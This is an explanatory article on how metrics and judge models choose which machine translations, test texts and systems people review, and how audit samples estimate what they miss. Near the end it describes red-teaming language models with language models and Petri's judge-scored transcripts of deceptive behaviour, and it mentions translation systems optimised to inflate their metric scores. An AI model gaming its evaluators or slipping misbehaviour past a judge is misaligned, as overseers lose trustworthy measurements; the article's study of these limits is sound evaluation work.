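Zouhar and colleagues point out a bias in their own results. GPT-4 had translated one of the 13 sets, and that set ranked first both with GEMBA and with people who saw GEMBA's hints. They suggest using two different language models to mark the errors. They also advise against using the protocol to collect human scores for evaluating metrics, because one metric's hints would already have influenced those scores. And they couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen the WMT data in training.

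A judge that uses the same model as a system may also share some of its mistakes, which is a greater risk when people skip segments. An annotator who reads a GPT-4 translation can still add an error that the GPT-4 judge overlooked. If the evaluator skips the segment and gives it 100, the score doesn't count that error.

*ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It tests how well metrics separate segments with an error from segments without one, again on English to German texts from 2023. Its measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a metric gives a randomly chosen segment with an error a worse score than a randomly chosen segment without one. Guessing gives 0.5. GEMBA's AUC was 0.833 on the weakest of three translation systems, 0.801 on the middle one and only 0.690 on GPT-4. The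 AUC of CometKiwi, which isn't built on GPT-4, fell from 0.808 to 0.750 to 0.715 across the same systems.

Both metrics did worse on better systems, probably because the remaining errors are subtler. GEMBA declined more steeply and fell behind CometKiwi only on GPT-4's translations, which could be because GEMBA and GPT-4 make similar mistakes. However, the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between the metrics could be due to chance. Because both metrics declined, an evaluator who sets a cut-off using an older system's translations may miss a larger share of the errors in its successor's.

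### Missed major errors in a 2026 test

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, measured how many major errors a score cut-off misses in translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Three language models translated 15,493 passages into English. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored a sample of the translations using a GEMBA prompt without reference translations. Metzger calculated the percentage of major errors people would catch, and therefore the percentage they would miss, if they read only the translations with the worst average scores.

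| Share of translations that people read | Missed, by language models' labels | Missed, by Metzger's labels | Missed with weaker judges, by Metzger's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.6% | 75.8% | 81.3% |
| 10% | 18.4% | 52.7% | 63.7% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 26.4% | 44.0% |

The same three language models scored the 3,000 translations and labelled the errors in them, so the column based on their labels is less reassuring at 20% than it looks. The models saw a published human translation only when labelling, but any misunderstanding of Pali that they kept would make them miss the same error in both steps.

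Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the translations and found 91 major errors. The miss rates in the upper rows are high partly because people read so few translations. Someone who reads 5% of the 500 reads 25, and can catch at most 25 of the 91 errors however good the metric is. Someone who reads 20% reads 100, enough to catch all 91, but would still have missed 24. With weaker judges, from the same class as the models that had translated the texts, they would have missed 40.

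A fixed cut-off gave a similar result. If people read only the translations that at least one of the three strong judges scored at 60 or below, they would read 111 of the 500 and miss 22 of the major errors (24%). With a cut-off of 50, they would read 81 and miss 34 (37%).

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Metzger deliberately filled the sample of 500 with difficult cases. A hundred of them were translations that the scores ranked as fairly safe although the labelling models had found an error. He was also the only human judge. A miss rate between 5% and 26% at a budget of 20% seems plausible for these texts, but that range is too wide to plan with. The choice of metric also mattered a great deal. A version of CometKiwi ranked the translations almost at random, so its scores would have been little help in choosing which ones to skip.

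Many projects that use such a cut-off can run it without human judgements, so they may never find out what it misses. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), for instance, a language-model judge accepts translated test questions that score at least 98% and sends the rest to automatic correction. The number of questions with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170. If the judge produced both counts, as the procedure suggests, they exclude errors in translations it wrongly accepted.

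Skipping these outputs could do harm in medical translation. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists correct 310 radiology reports that DeepL had translated from German into English. They then tested whether metrics and language-model judges could identify the reports that needed review, and concluded that such translations still need expert review.

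### When skipping is worth the risk

If people have judged every translation in a sample, an evaluator can use it to choose the cut-off. Garland and Berger sort the sample by the metric's score and count how many segments with errors would go unread at each possible cut-off. For the AI-assisted study, this number is 2.9 per 100 segments in the sample. The evaluator can then choose the cut-off that fits the budget, or find how much people must read to keep the number below a limit.

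To balance the two, the evaluator has to decide how much worse a missed error is than a needless review. Suppose it is ten times worse. Reading another batch of segments is then worthwhile if it has at least one segment with an error for every ten without, or 1 in 11. Garland and Berger express the same rule as a slope on a graph that plots the share of errors caught against the share of good segments that people read. If one segment in six has an error, there are five good segments for every bad one, and the best cut-off is where the slope falls to (1/10) × 5 = 1/2.

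If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless review, skipping is right only when fewer than 1 in 11 of the skipped segments, or 9%, contain an error. Skipping would therefore have been a mistake in the AI-assisted study, where translators noticed an error in about 12% of the segments in which GEMBA found none. If a missed error were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 1 in 6, or 17%, and skipping would have been right. An evaluator who wants only a ranking might accept a factor of five, but even a factor of ten is far too small when the text gives the dose of a drug.

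The calculation treats all errors as equally bad and is valid only for translations like those in the sample. Garland and Berger ask that the two match in language pair, domain, type of text and translation system, and that the sample contain roughly 50 segments with errors and 50 without.

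## Letting metrics choose the systems and test texts that people judge

The organisers of an evaluation first decide which systems people will judge and on which texts. At WMT in 2025, automatic scores helped decide both. Human judges never see any output from an excluded system or any translation of an excluded text.

### How WMT chose systems in 2025

The round had 60 systems, far more than people could judge. For English to Egyptian Arabic, 37 systems competed for 18 places in the human evaluation. The organisers ranked systems by a combined score called AutoRank, which for most languages used five metrics: two language-model judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A), two trained metrics that use a reference where one exists (MetricX and XCOMET), and CometKiwi, which uses no reference. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, AutoRank used only chrF++.

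The metrics have different scales, so the organisers first rescale them. If *x* is a system's average score on one metric, its rescaled score is

*z* = (*x* − median) / (highest − 25th percentile),

where the median, highest score and 25th percentile are taken over all the systems. Dividing by the distance to the lowest score instead would let one terrible system squeeze the others together. AutoRank averages a system's *z* values and converts the averages to a scale on which the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems.

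The organisers then took the eight best "constrained" systems, which have at most 20 billion parameters and publicly released weights. They added the best remaining systems, constrained or not, until they had about 18. Kocmi and colleagues state that the other systems kept their AutoRank position as their official result. If each system is counted once per language pair, the published tables contain 291 entries that people judged and 306 that they didn't, so just over half of the official results were based on metrics alone.

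### The Egyptian Arabic ranking

The metrics disagreed sharply about the translations into Egyptian Arabic. The table combines metric scores from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* with the human scores published later.

| System | Place by AutoRank (of 37) | GPT-4.1 judge | XCOMET | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 75.0 | 0.388 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2 | 73.3 | 0.337 | 1.4 |
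| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 84.5 | 0.267 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 84.1 | 0.265 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 15 | 80.0 | 0.238 | 74.0 |
| AyaExpanse-32B | 16 | 68.8 | 0.261 | not judged |
| IRB-MT | 22 | 67.5 | 0.236 | 51.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23 | 70.0 | 0.234 | not judged |

Both language-model judges scored Gemini higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher by larger margins. Gemini's 9.5-point lead on the GPT-4.1 judge becomes 9.5/28.4 = 0.33 after rescaling, and its lead on Command A becomes 0.15. Shy-hunyuan-MT leads by 0.80 on CometKiwi, 0.72 on XCOMET and 0.45 on MetricX. Averaging all five scores puts Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.30 ahead, in first place, with Gemini in eighth.

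People gave the four systems at the top of this ranking less than 4 points out of 100, probably because they wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. Kocmi and colleagues think quality estimation metrics would probably miss this error because they usually aren't told the target language. The organisers named the language in the prompt for the two judges, which may be why the judges came closer to the human ranking. For the 18 systems that people judged, the rank correlation with the human scores works out at −0.27 for AutoRank and 0.75 for the GPT-4.1 judge alone. But even that judge gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 points, so its score did not reflect how badly people would rate the wrong variety.

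The evaluation came out well partly because it had room for 18 systems. If the organisers had evaluated only the top seven by AutoRank, the best human score would have been 34.6, and they would have missed GPT-4.1, which scored 77.0. The eight places reserved for constrained systems also helped. IRB-MT, which prompts a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, ranked only 22nd by AutoRank but got one of these places and finished sixth of the 18 in the human evaluation.

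### How often the metrics were right

Egyptian Arabic was by far the worst case. The rank correlation between AutoRank and the human scores of the judged systems is 0.28 for Maasai and between 0.63 and 0.95 for the other 14 language pairs, with a median of 0.80 over all 16. These correlations leave out the systems that the metrics rated worst. Including them would probably raise most of the correlations, since some of those systems were clearly poor.

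Shy-hunyuan-MT shows how large AutoRank's errors usually were. AutoRank put it first in 15 language pairs. Among the machine systems in those pairs, people put it first once, between second and fifth twelve times, seventh for Japanese and joint twelfth for Egyptian Arabic. Its training signal came partly from a larger version of XCOMET and a GEMBA judge, which would inflate its scores on similar metrics. The organisers had warned in the preliminary ranking that some systems were optimised for the metrics in AutoRank. They combined several metrics to reduce the effect, but acknowledged that trained metrics tend to agree with one another and that developers may also have optimised for language-model judges. Agreement among three trained metrics is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judgements.

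chrF++ happened to avoid this problem for Bhojpuri. It placed Shy-hunyuan-MT near the bottom of the judged systems, and people gave the system 1.7 points. A string-matching metric compares the output with a reference in the right language, so it usually penalises text in another one. It did much worse for Maasai, but no system scored above 10 there with people, which left little difference in quality to detect.

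### The systems that nobody judged

The judged systems with the worst metric scores were closest to the cut-off, so their human rankings offer some evidence about the systems that were not judged. In 13 of the 16 language pairs, none of the six judged systems that AutoRank placed lowest ranked in the top six by human judgement. One did in Chinese, one in Maasai, and three in Egyptian Arabic. It is therefore unlikely that the organisers often left out one of the best systems, but they may well have for Egyptian Arabic.

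AyaExpanse-32B missed a place there by a tenth of a point on the AutoRank scale, just behind Command A, which people ranked second. Llama 4 Maverick had nearly the same AutoRank score as IRB-MT and a better score from the GPT-4.1 judge. Neither would necessarily have done well. People gave AyaExpanse-8B, a smaller model from the same family as AyaExpanse-32B, only 2.0 points, so the larger one may also have written the wrong variety of Arabic. Whether a system wrote Egyptian Arabic matters most, and its AutoRank position gives almost no indication of that.

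An Egyptian reader could find out quickly, since WMT publishes the outputs. In a future round, the organisers could also reserve one or two places for systems drawn at random from those below the cut-off. Or they could give places to systems on which the metrics disagree, but there would be many candidates. For each metric, Kocmi and colleagues sorted the translations of every paragraph into ten groups by score. In 24% of cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least six groups apart.

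### Choosing difficult texts

WMT also used automatic predictions to choose test texts. The best machine translation systems had got near-perfect scores on the 2024 test set. On texts that easy, people can't tell which of the leading systems is better or see where they still fail. The 2025 findings paper is subtitled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*.

To find harder texts, the organisers used a method from *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti et al., 2025). The paper measures a text's difficulty for a given model and target language by the quality score that people give the model's translation. A lower score means a harder text. An estimator has to predict this score without seeing the translation.

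Simple estimators count words, look for rare words or measure how deeply the grammar is nested. Others use a language model to estimate how much skill the translation would require. The "artificial crowd" method averages a metric's scores for translations of the text by several models. WMT used Sentinel-src, a neural network that learns to predict human scores from the source text alone. Its original purpose was to expose a flaw in metrics by showing how much of a translation's score can be guessed without reading the translation.

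Proietti and colleagues compared these on the WMT 2024 data. For each translation system, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores of all the texts, and averaged the results over systems and languages.

| Estimator | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Best possible with one score per text | 0.224 |
| Sentinel-src, 2024 version | 0.182 |
| Artificial crowd, two metrics | 0.166 and 0.177 |
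| Text length | 0.121 |
| Language-model judges | 0.072 to 0.104 |
| Rare words | −0.040 |

A correlation of 0.182 means that, given two texts, Sentinel-src picks the one that a system translates worse about 59% of the time, if ties are ignored. Even the best possible estimator that gives each text the same score for every system and language would be right only about 61% of the time, because systems often do badly on different texts. The correlation between the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 on the same texts was only 0.221, and the correlations between human translators and the four machine systems ranged from 0.109 to 0.137. So Sentinel-src is close to the 61% limit, but it will still keep many easy texts and drop many that some systems would have got wrong.

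In 2025, the organisers scored each paragraph with a newer version of Sentinel-src, averaged the scores over the document and kept the hardest documents. They then checked these by hand and removed garbled ones. They did this for news, speech and social media, the only domains with enough material. For speech, they started with about 2,700 videos per language, dropped 90% in the sampling and about two-thirds of the rest in the manual check. After the systems had translated everything, the organisers cut the test set again, by half, and kept the texts whose translations differed most in wording.

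### Hard texts that an estimator misses

Sentinel-src learns from earlier human scores, so it can detect only difficulties that earlier judges noticed and penalised. If hurried annotators overlooked wrong numbers, it will rate texts full of numbers as easy. The results for literary texts suggest that this can happen. Those texts got the highest human scores in 2025, which surprised Kocmi and colleagues. The scores may be high partly because nobody had selected the texts for difficulty. But Kocmi and colleagues also suggest that annotators who look for errors may give a high score to an error-free translation that loses the author's voice. An estimator trained on such scores would learn that fiction is easy to translate.

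An estimator can also miss new weaknesses. The 2025 version was trained on translations from 2024 and earlier, so it can't identify texts that are difficult only for newer models. An artificial crowd that includes a newer model could reveal such texts, but only if its metric penalises the errors.

Some failures don't depend on how difficult the source text is. A system that always writes Modern Standard Arabic will do so for a weather report as well as for a philosophical essay, so selecting hard texts neither helps nor does harm. Selecting them does harm when a failure occurs mainly in texts that look simple, such as short instructions that include a dose.

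Averaging over a document can also hide difficulty. Suppose Sentinel-src predicts scores of 95, 95, 95 and 55 for the four paragraphs of one document, and 80 for every paragraph of another. The averages are 85 and 80, so the second document counts as harder, and the organisers might drop the first, along with the paragraph that most needed checking.

### Whether easy texts are worth judging

Dropping easy texts still makes sense when the goal is to rank systems, even if it loses a few informative texts. If every system translates a paragraph perfectly, people could better spend their time judging a harder one that separates some of the systems.

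But the argument assumes that the systems get these texts right, and at this stage the organisers have only a prediction. If a text seems easy because the metric or earlier judges missed errors in its translations, judging it would not be a waste. The evaluator can't distinguish such texts from easy ones without having people read some translations of texts that the estimator rates as easy.

Harder texts don't guarantee a clearer ranking. Even with texts selected to be hard, the 18 judged systems for English to Ukrainian all scored between 79.8 and 90.3. Scores for Maasai were very low instead. People gave the systems between 0.5 and 9.8 and the human translation only 9.6, so easier texts might have separated the systems better.

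### Judging every system in 2026

WMT changed how it chooses systems for human evaluation in 2026. In March, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would judge all systems, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". The organisers also decided not to publish a preliminary metric-based ranking. However, they may still remove obviously broken systems and, if there are extremely many submissions, the worst unconstrained ones. WMT doesn't explain how it would identify those, but automatic scores would be the obvious way before people have judged anything.

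To make this affordable, annotators were to see several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professional translators on ten sets of English to Japanese translations, one of them by people. Judging each translation of a segment took 77.8 seconds on average when it was shown alone and 53.7 seconds when three were shown together. At those rates, the time needed to judge 18 systems one at a time would be enough to judge 26 three at a time. Two translators' scores for the same translation also differed less, by 17 points on average instead of 20.

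However, they marked fewer errors per segment with three translations on the screen (1.5) than with one (1.9). Perhaps comparing translations stopped them from marking things that weren't wrong, or perhaps they read each translation less carefully. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters to an evaluator looking for failures. Seeing the translations together should make it easier to notice a sentence that only one of them leaves out, but not a mistake that all three share.

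The other part of the plan is dynamic sampling, in which the organisers judge weaker systems less and less as the evaluation goes on. WMT published the general idea before the evaluation but not the exact rule. One possible rule is an optional "ε-greedy" mode in Pearmut, the annotation tool that WMT chose. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, say this mode favours the top-performing models. Under a rule of this type, the program usually picks one of the current leading models, but with a small probability ε it picks any model at random.

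Suppose a language pair has 40 systems and money for 7,500 judgements, about as many as Egyptian Arabic had in 2025. If ε is 0.2, the program assigns 1,500 of them at random, or about 37 per system, including systems below the cut-off, which got none in 2025. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a system's average over 37 judgements has a standard error of about 4. That is too large to separate systems with similar scores, but the averages would easily show that a system scoring 52, like IRB-MT, is better than one scoring 3.

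The plan implies that "weaker" means weaker according to the human scores so far. If so, early human scores replace the metric in choosing systems. These scores can mislead too, because a good system may happen to get difficult texts or a strict annotator at the start. But these mistakes are random and further judgements can correct them, whereas a metric that ignores the language variety will make the same mistake on every text.

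Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation gets a slightly lower score when a much better one is on the same screen. If the program shows the leading systems more and more often, a system judged late will appear beside stronger systems than one judged early will. The effect on scores was very small in their experiment, so it would matter mainly for systems that are nearly tied.

The findings paper is due to appear with the conference in November. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a Cohere translation model, already cites it under the subtitle *Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale*. WMT has announced changes to how it chooses systems but not to how it chooses texts. If the organisers again drop the documents that an estimator rates as easy, people will judge every system but won't see how it translates those documents.

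## Drawing an audit sample from the accepted outputs

The most direct way to find out what a metric has missed is to have people read a random selection of the outputs it accepted, called an audit sample. The sample may not contain every kind of hidden failure, but it lets an evaluator estimate an upper limit on how many hidden failures there are. The evaluator can work out roughly how tight that limit will be before paying for any judgements.

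### Setting up the audit

The evaluator fixes the metric, its version and the cut-off, and then lists the accepted outputs. If people work down a ranking until the money runs out, the accepted outputs are the ones they didn't reach. The cut-off has to stay fixed until the audit ends, because moving it may put some audited outputs on the flagged side, and the sample would then no longer represent the outputs that nobody reads.

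Outputs without a score need a separate list. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes an analysis in which two language models rated how another model had conducted 893 simulated safety tests. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly about weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined to rate 9. The researchers dropped any test that neither model had rated. In a search for failures, the same rule could remove outputs on the most dangerous subjects from both the flagged and the accepted groups.

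A program can draw the sample by giving each accepted output a random number and taking the 300 with the lowest numbers. An evaluator who wants to compare models needs a sample from each. Replacing outputs that are hard to assess with easier ones could make the accepted outputs look better than they are. It is safer to ask a second judge about the hard ones or to count them as possible failures.

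The judges shouldn't see the metric's scores or know which outputs it accepted. Mixing the audit sample with flagged outputs hides which ones were accepted and also keeps the judges alert. In the 10,000-output example, about one in three flagged outputs fails, compared with only one in 60 accepted ones. A judge who has read 60 good translations in a row may stop looking closely.

The judges record the type and severity of each failure before the evaluator looks up its metric score. A failure that scored just above the cut-off may only require a slightly stricter cut-off, but one that scored near the top suggests that the metric cannot detect that kind of failure, which no practical cut-off would fix.

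False alarms by the judges matter more when failures are rare. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of posts on a platform break a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the others as violations, about half of the reported violations are false. If the judges of the first model's outputs wrongly mark 1% of the good ones as failures, an audit of 300 will report about 5 real failures and 3 false ones. The evaluator would then estimate 240 hidden failures instead of 150. A second person can check the eight reported failures with little extra work.

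### How many outputs to read

Suppose that a share *p* of the accepted outputs fail. The chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all good is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible after a clean audit, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If people read a sample of 300 accepted outputs and find no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the accepted outputs fail. With 9,000 accepted outputs, that still allows about 90 hidden failures. The limit on the rate depends on how many outputs people read and hardly at all on how many were accepted. With 900,000 accepted outputs, a sample of 300 with no failures would give the same 1% limit, which allows about 9,000 failures.

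If the audit does find failures, the number 3 in the formula has to be larger. The table gives approximate values at 95% confidence.

| Failures found | Estimated failures in 9,000, from an audit of 300 | Upper limit in 9,000, from an audit of 300 | Audit size for an upper limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 300 |
| 1 | 30 | 140 | 470 |
| 2 | 60 | 190 | 630 |
| 5 | 150 | 310 | 1,050 |

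An audit of 300 outputs would contain about 5 failures for the first model in the example and about 14 for the second. These counts give only rough estimates of the number of hidden failures. The 95% interval is about 50 to 345 for the first model and about 230 to 690 for the second, so the two overlap. But about 9 of the second model's 14 failures would be of the new kind, in which the model leaves out a sentence when the source text contains a table. The main reason to record kinds of failure as well as totals is that nine failures of the same kind would be hard to overlook.

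The limits are weaker for parts of the sample. If only 30 of the 300 outputs are in Icelandic and all 30 are good, up to 10% of the accepted Icelandic outputs could still fail.

The formula also assumes that the judges notice every failure. The evaluator can check this by adding outputs with planted errors to the batch. In the AI-assisted study, annotators with hints marked 71% of the planted errors. If the judges notice the same share of real failures, 300 clean outputs count as only 213, and the limit rises from 90 hidden failures to about 127.

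### Deciding beforehand what would change the selector

Before anyone reads the sample, the evaluator should write down what result would lead them to change the selector. Otherwise, they could easily see three failures and then decide that three is acceptable.

Suppose the evaluator can tolerate a failure rate of 0.5% among accepted outputs. The simplest rule is to read 600 of them and keep the selector only if all are good. However, this rule often rejects good selectors. A selector with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only a 55% chance of passing. Reading 1,260 outputs and allowing up to two failures raises that chance to 87%, with the same protection against a failure rate of 0.5%.

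Serious failures need a stricter rule. A single wrong drug dose might justify having people read every accepted output that contains a dose. If the failures are all of one kind, an extra check may be enough, such as a program that compares numbers. If they have nothing in common, the evaluator may have to choose a larger share of outputs at random instead of by the metric.

After any change, the evaluator needs a new random sample from the newly accepted outputs. The evaluator may be tempted to keep making changes and auditing until the selector passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes lawyers doing this. They draw a sample of unread documents, and if it contains a relevant one, they use the sample to train their software and try again later. Repeated audits are unreliable because a selector that is just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing each one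 has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten, if the changes in between don't improve it. To allow two attempts, the evaluator can use 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, which means reading 370 outputs each time instead of 300 for the same bound.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers use an elusion test to audit what a selector left out. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for those the other side is entitled to see. Lawyers use search terms or trained software to decide which ones to read. For the elusion test, they read a random sample of the documents presumed irrelevant, known as the null set. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant. The law firm Hunton describes a case in which the court found such a test reasonable and proportional. The party doing the search would have to hand over any relevant documents it found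 in the sample, and the other side could then ask for a further search.

In the patent dispute *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, the null set included documents that matched no search term and documents that reviewers had read and judged irrelevant, according to the law firm Sidley. In the court record published by FindLaw, the null set contained 590,706 documents. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of them and found two more that it had to hand over. The elusion rate was therefore 0.08%, which suggests that the search had missed about 490 documents. With only two found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,780.

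The sample size was close to the customary 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that this many documents are enough to estimate elusion within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, and remarks on the profession's "odd fixation" with the number. Two percentage points of this null set would be about 11,800 documents. The actual estimate was much more precise, because the customary size allows for the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. An evaluator should still base the sample size on how many hidden failures would be acceptable, as in the table above.

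A low elusion rate can also hide a poor search. Missing 490 relevant documents is a loss of about 1% if the search found 50,000 others, but almost half if it found only 500. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that an elusion sample alone can lead people to overestimate how much a search found, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. Evaluators of text have the same problem. Only 1.7% of the first model's accepted outputs fail, but these are 30% of all its failures.

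Elusion tests remain popular because the alternatives take a lot of work when relevant documents are rare. ACEDS points out that estimating the completeness of a search from a random sample of all the documents then requires a very large sample. But in an elusion test, the party that carried out the search also reviews the sample, and it has an interest in finding no relevant documents. A developer who audits its own selector has a similar interest in finding no failures. Hiding the metric's decisions from the judges can keep that interest from affecting their judgments, which is another reason to do it.

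### Measuring harmful content on platforms

Online platforms audit their classifiers on a much larger scale. They also publish counts of what the classifiers caught, but those counts reveal little about what the classifiers missed.

In 2021, the technology site YugaTech reported that YouTube had removed more than 83 million videos since 2018 and that automated flagging detected 94% of all rule-breaking content. A company can calculate such a share only from violations it knows about, so a violation that neither the software nor a user reported doesn't lower it. Removal counts are also ambiguous because they rise both when a classifier improves and when people post more harmful material.

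YouTube introduced a different figure that year in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. To calculate it, YouTube takes a sample of all views, sends the videos to reviewers, and estimates the percentage of views that went to videos breaking its rules. The figure in Google's *Transparency Report* leaves out spam, and it also depends on what the rules prohibit. In 2025, Google tightened its policy on online gambling, and the rate rose slightly even though the videos hadn't necessarily changed. Judges in a repeated audit likewise need to use the same definition of a failure each time.

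Meta (2022) also separates the two kinds of figure. It measures enforcement by the amount of content it acted on, and estimates how much violating content remains by prevalence, the share of views that went to such content. Facebook (2019) gives the reason. People sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detected or reported it, and only a sample of everything people see can measure that exposure.

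Reviewers at Meta label a sample of views by hand. If two disagree, a third decides. For some types of violation, the company samples more heavily where violations are more likely. Violations can be extremely rare, as with hate speech, which accounts for about 5 in every 10,000 views according to Rosen (2021) in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. When reviewers find too few violations for an estimate, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as 0.04%. With plain random sampling, a limit that low would require a sample of 7,500 views with no violations. Even then, it would apply only to the places sampled, which account for over 90% of views but don't include private messages.

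At Pinterest, classifiers help choose the sample but don't exclude any posts from it. A post's chance of being sampled depends on its views and a classifier's risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps the chance above zero, and posts without a score get a typical one. This method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, in samples of the same size. Dobi and colleagues also show in a simulation that the score can have too much influence. Weighting posts by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but weighting them by its fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as the narrowed one. Under the fourth-power weighting, a violation with a low score rarely enters the sample, and when it does, it has to represent a very large number of others.

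Pinterest can collect between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for each of the policies described because a language model does most of the labelling. People check a random sample of the labels. Without that check, the measurement would miss whatever the language model consistently misses.

### Finding failures that are too rare for a random sample

The formula for a clean audit also gives the number of outputs people must read to find a rare failure. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 2,000 outputs, they must read about 3 × 2,000 = 6,000, which takes 100 hours at a minute each. If there are only 9,000 accepted outputs, about 4,400 are enough because each one read leaves fewer that could contain the failures, but that is still nearly half the set.

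The evaluator can do better with a signal that doesn't depend on the metric. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 accepted outputs contain the failure, and that some signal marks 5,000 outputs, including 25 of those 50. One in 200 marked outputs contains the failure, so reading 600 of them at random is enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the signal misses the same failures as the metric, however, the evaluator may read all 600 and find none.

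Disagreement between metrics that work in different ways is one such signal. An output is worth checking if a trained metric scores it highly and a string-matching metric scores it very low. At WMT in 2025, two metrics often disagreed widely about the same translation, so an audit should start with the largest disagreements. It should also include outputs for unusual inputs, such as texts with tables, mixed languages or many abbreviations, particularly if nobody has tested the metric on them.

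User complaints can reveal failures that no metric detects, but the number of complaints doesn't reliably show how common those failures are. At Pinterest, confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with the measured prevalence of violations. Some people don't report harmful material because they were looking for it. In translation, many readers don't know the source language, so they can't tell when a translation gives the wrong dose.

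Fixed rules can catch obvious mistakes by a judge model. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses them to find suspicious scores, such as credit for an empty output. A second judge from another model family reviews these cases and can set the score to zero. All other scores stand, so the rules help only with mistakes that somebody thought to look for.

The evaluator can test a signal the same way as a metric, by planting errors in outputs. If the signal marks only 5 of 100 outputs that contain wrong doses, reading the marked outputs is a poor way to find wrong doses.

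Two independent signals can also give a rough estimate of how many failures both have missed. Suppose user complaints lead people to 12 failures and disagreement between metrics leads them to 9, with 3 failures in both groups. Metric disagreement found 3 of the 12 failures found through complaints, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all failures, there are 9 × 4 = 36 in total. People have seen 18 of them, so another 18 remain. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a more general version of this method to document review and uses the estimate to decide when reviewers can stop. The estimate will be too low if both signals tend to find the same obvious failures, and it leaves out any failure that no signal can detect.

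For this reason, part of the audit should stay purely random even when it is unlikely to contain a rare failure. Reading 600 marked outputs establishes nothing certain about the 95,000 unmarked ones. A random sample of 300 with no failures puts an upper bound of 1% on the combined rate of all hidden failures, including kinds nobody has imagined, without assuming anything about how good the signals are.

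### Transcripts that a judge model selects

Developers who test how language models behave have far more text than people can read, so they often use another model to choose which outputs to review. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write 500,000 questions, put them to a chatbot, and used a classifier to detect offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. If 1% of the other replies were also offensive, it missed about 4,800.

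The classifier and the chatbot were versions of the same language model, Gopher, so they may have shared some weaknesses. Perez and colleagues also used the classifier to guide the search for better questions. In one experiment, they rewarded the question-writing model whenever the classifier rated a reply as offensive. The chatbot then gave offensive replies more than 40% of the time, according to the classifier, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". A search like this favours failures that the classifier detects over those it misses. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier may miss whole kinds of failure, and they suggest lowering the threshold for flagging. This catches more borderline replies, but still misses offensive ones that the classifier rates as harmless.

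*Petri*, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, extends the method to long simulated conversations. A researcher describes a scenario, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of the tested model's actions. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. In the first trial, 14 models went through 111 scenarios with each of five auditors, producing 555 transcripts per model. Anthropic intends the judge's scores to "surface the most concerning transcripts for human review".

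Which transcripts people read therefore depends on the judge. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85. OpenAI's o4-mini rated transcripts as less misaligned than the other judges did. GPT-5 seemed to favour models from OpenAI, its own developer, so a fixed cut-off on its scores would hide more of those models' transcripts. Anthropic sees some advantage in a judge whose scores vary, because such a judge is less likely to underrate a whole group of transcripts every time. But random variation can't help much if the judge doesn't detect a behaviour at all.

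The report on Petri acknowledges that the judge may miss subtle misbehaviour and strongly recommends that researchers exploring a new behaviour read a representative sample of transcripts. It doesn't give the number of failures found among the trial's low-scoring transcripts, so the trial provides no estimate of how many the judges missed.

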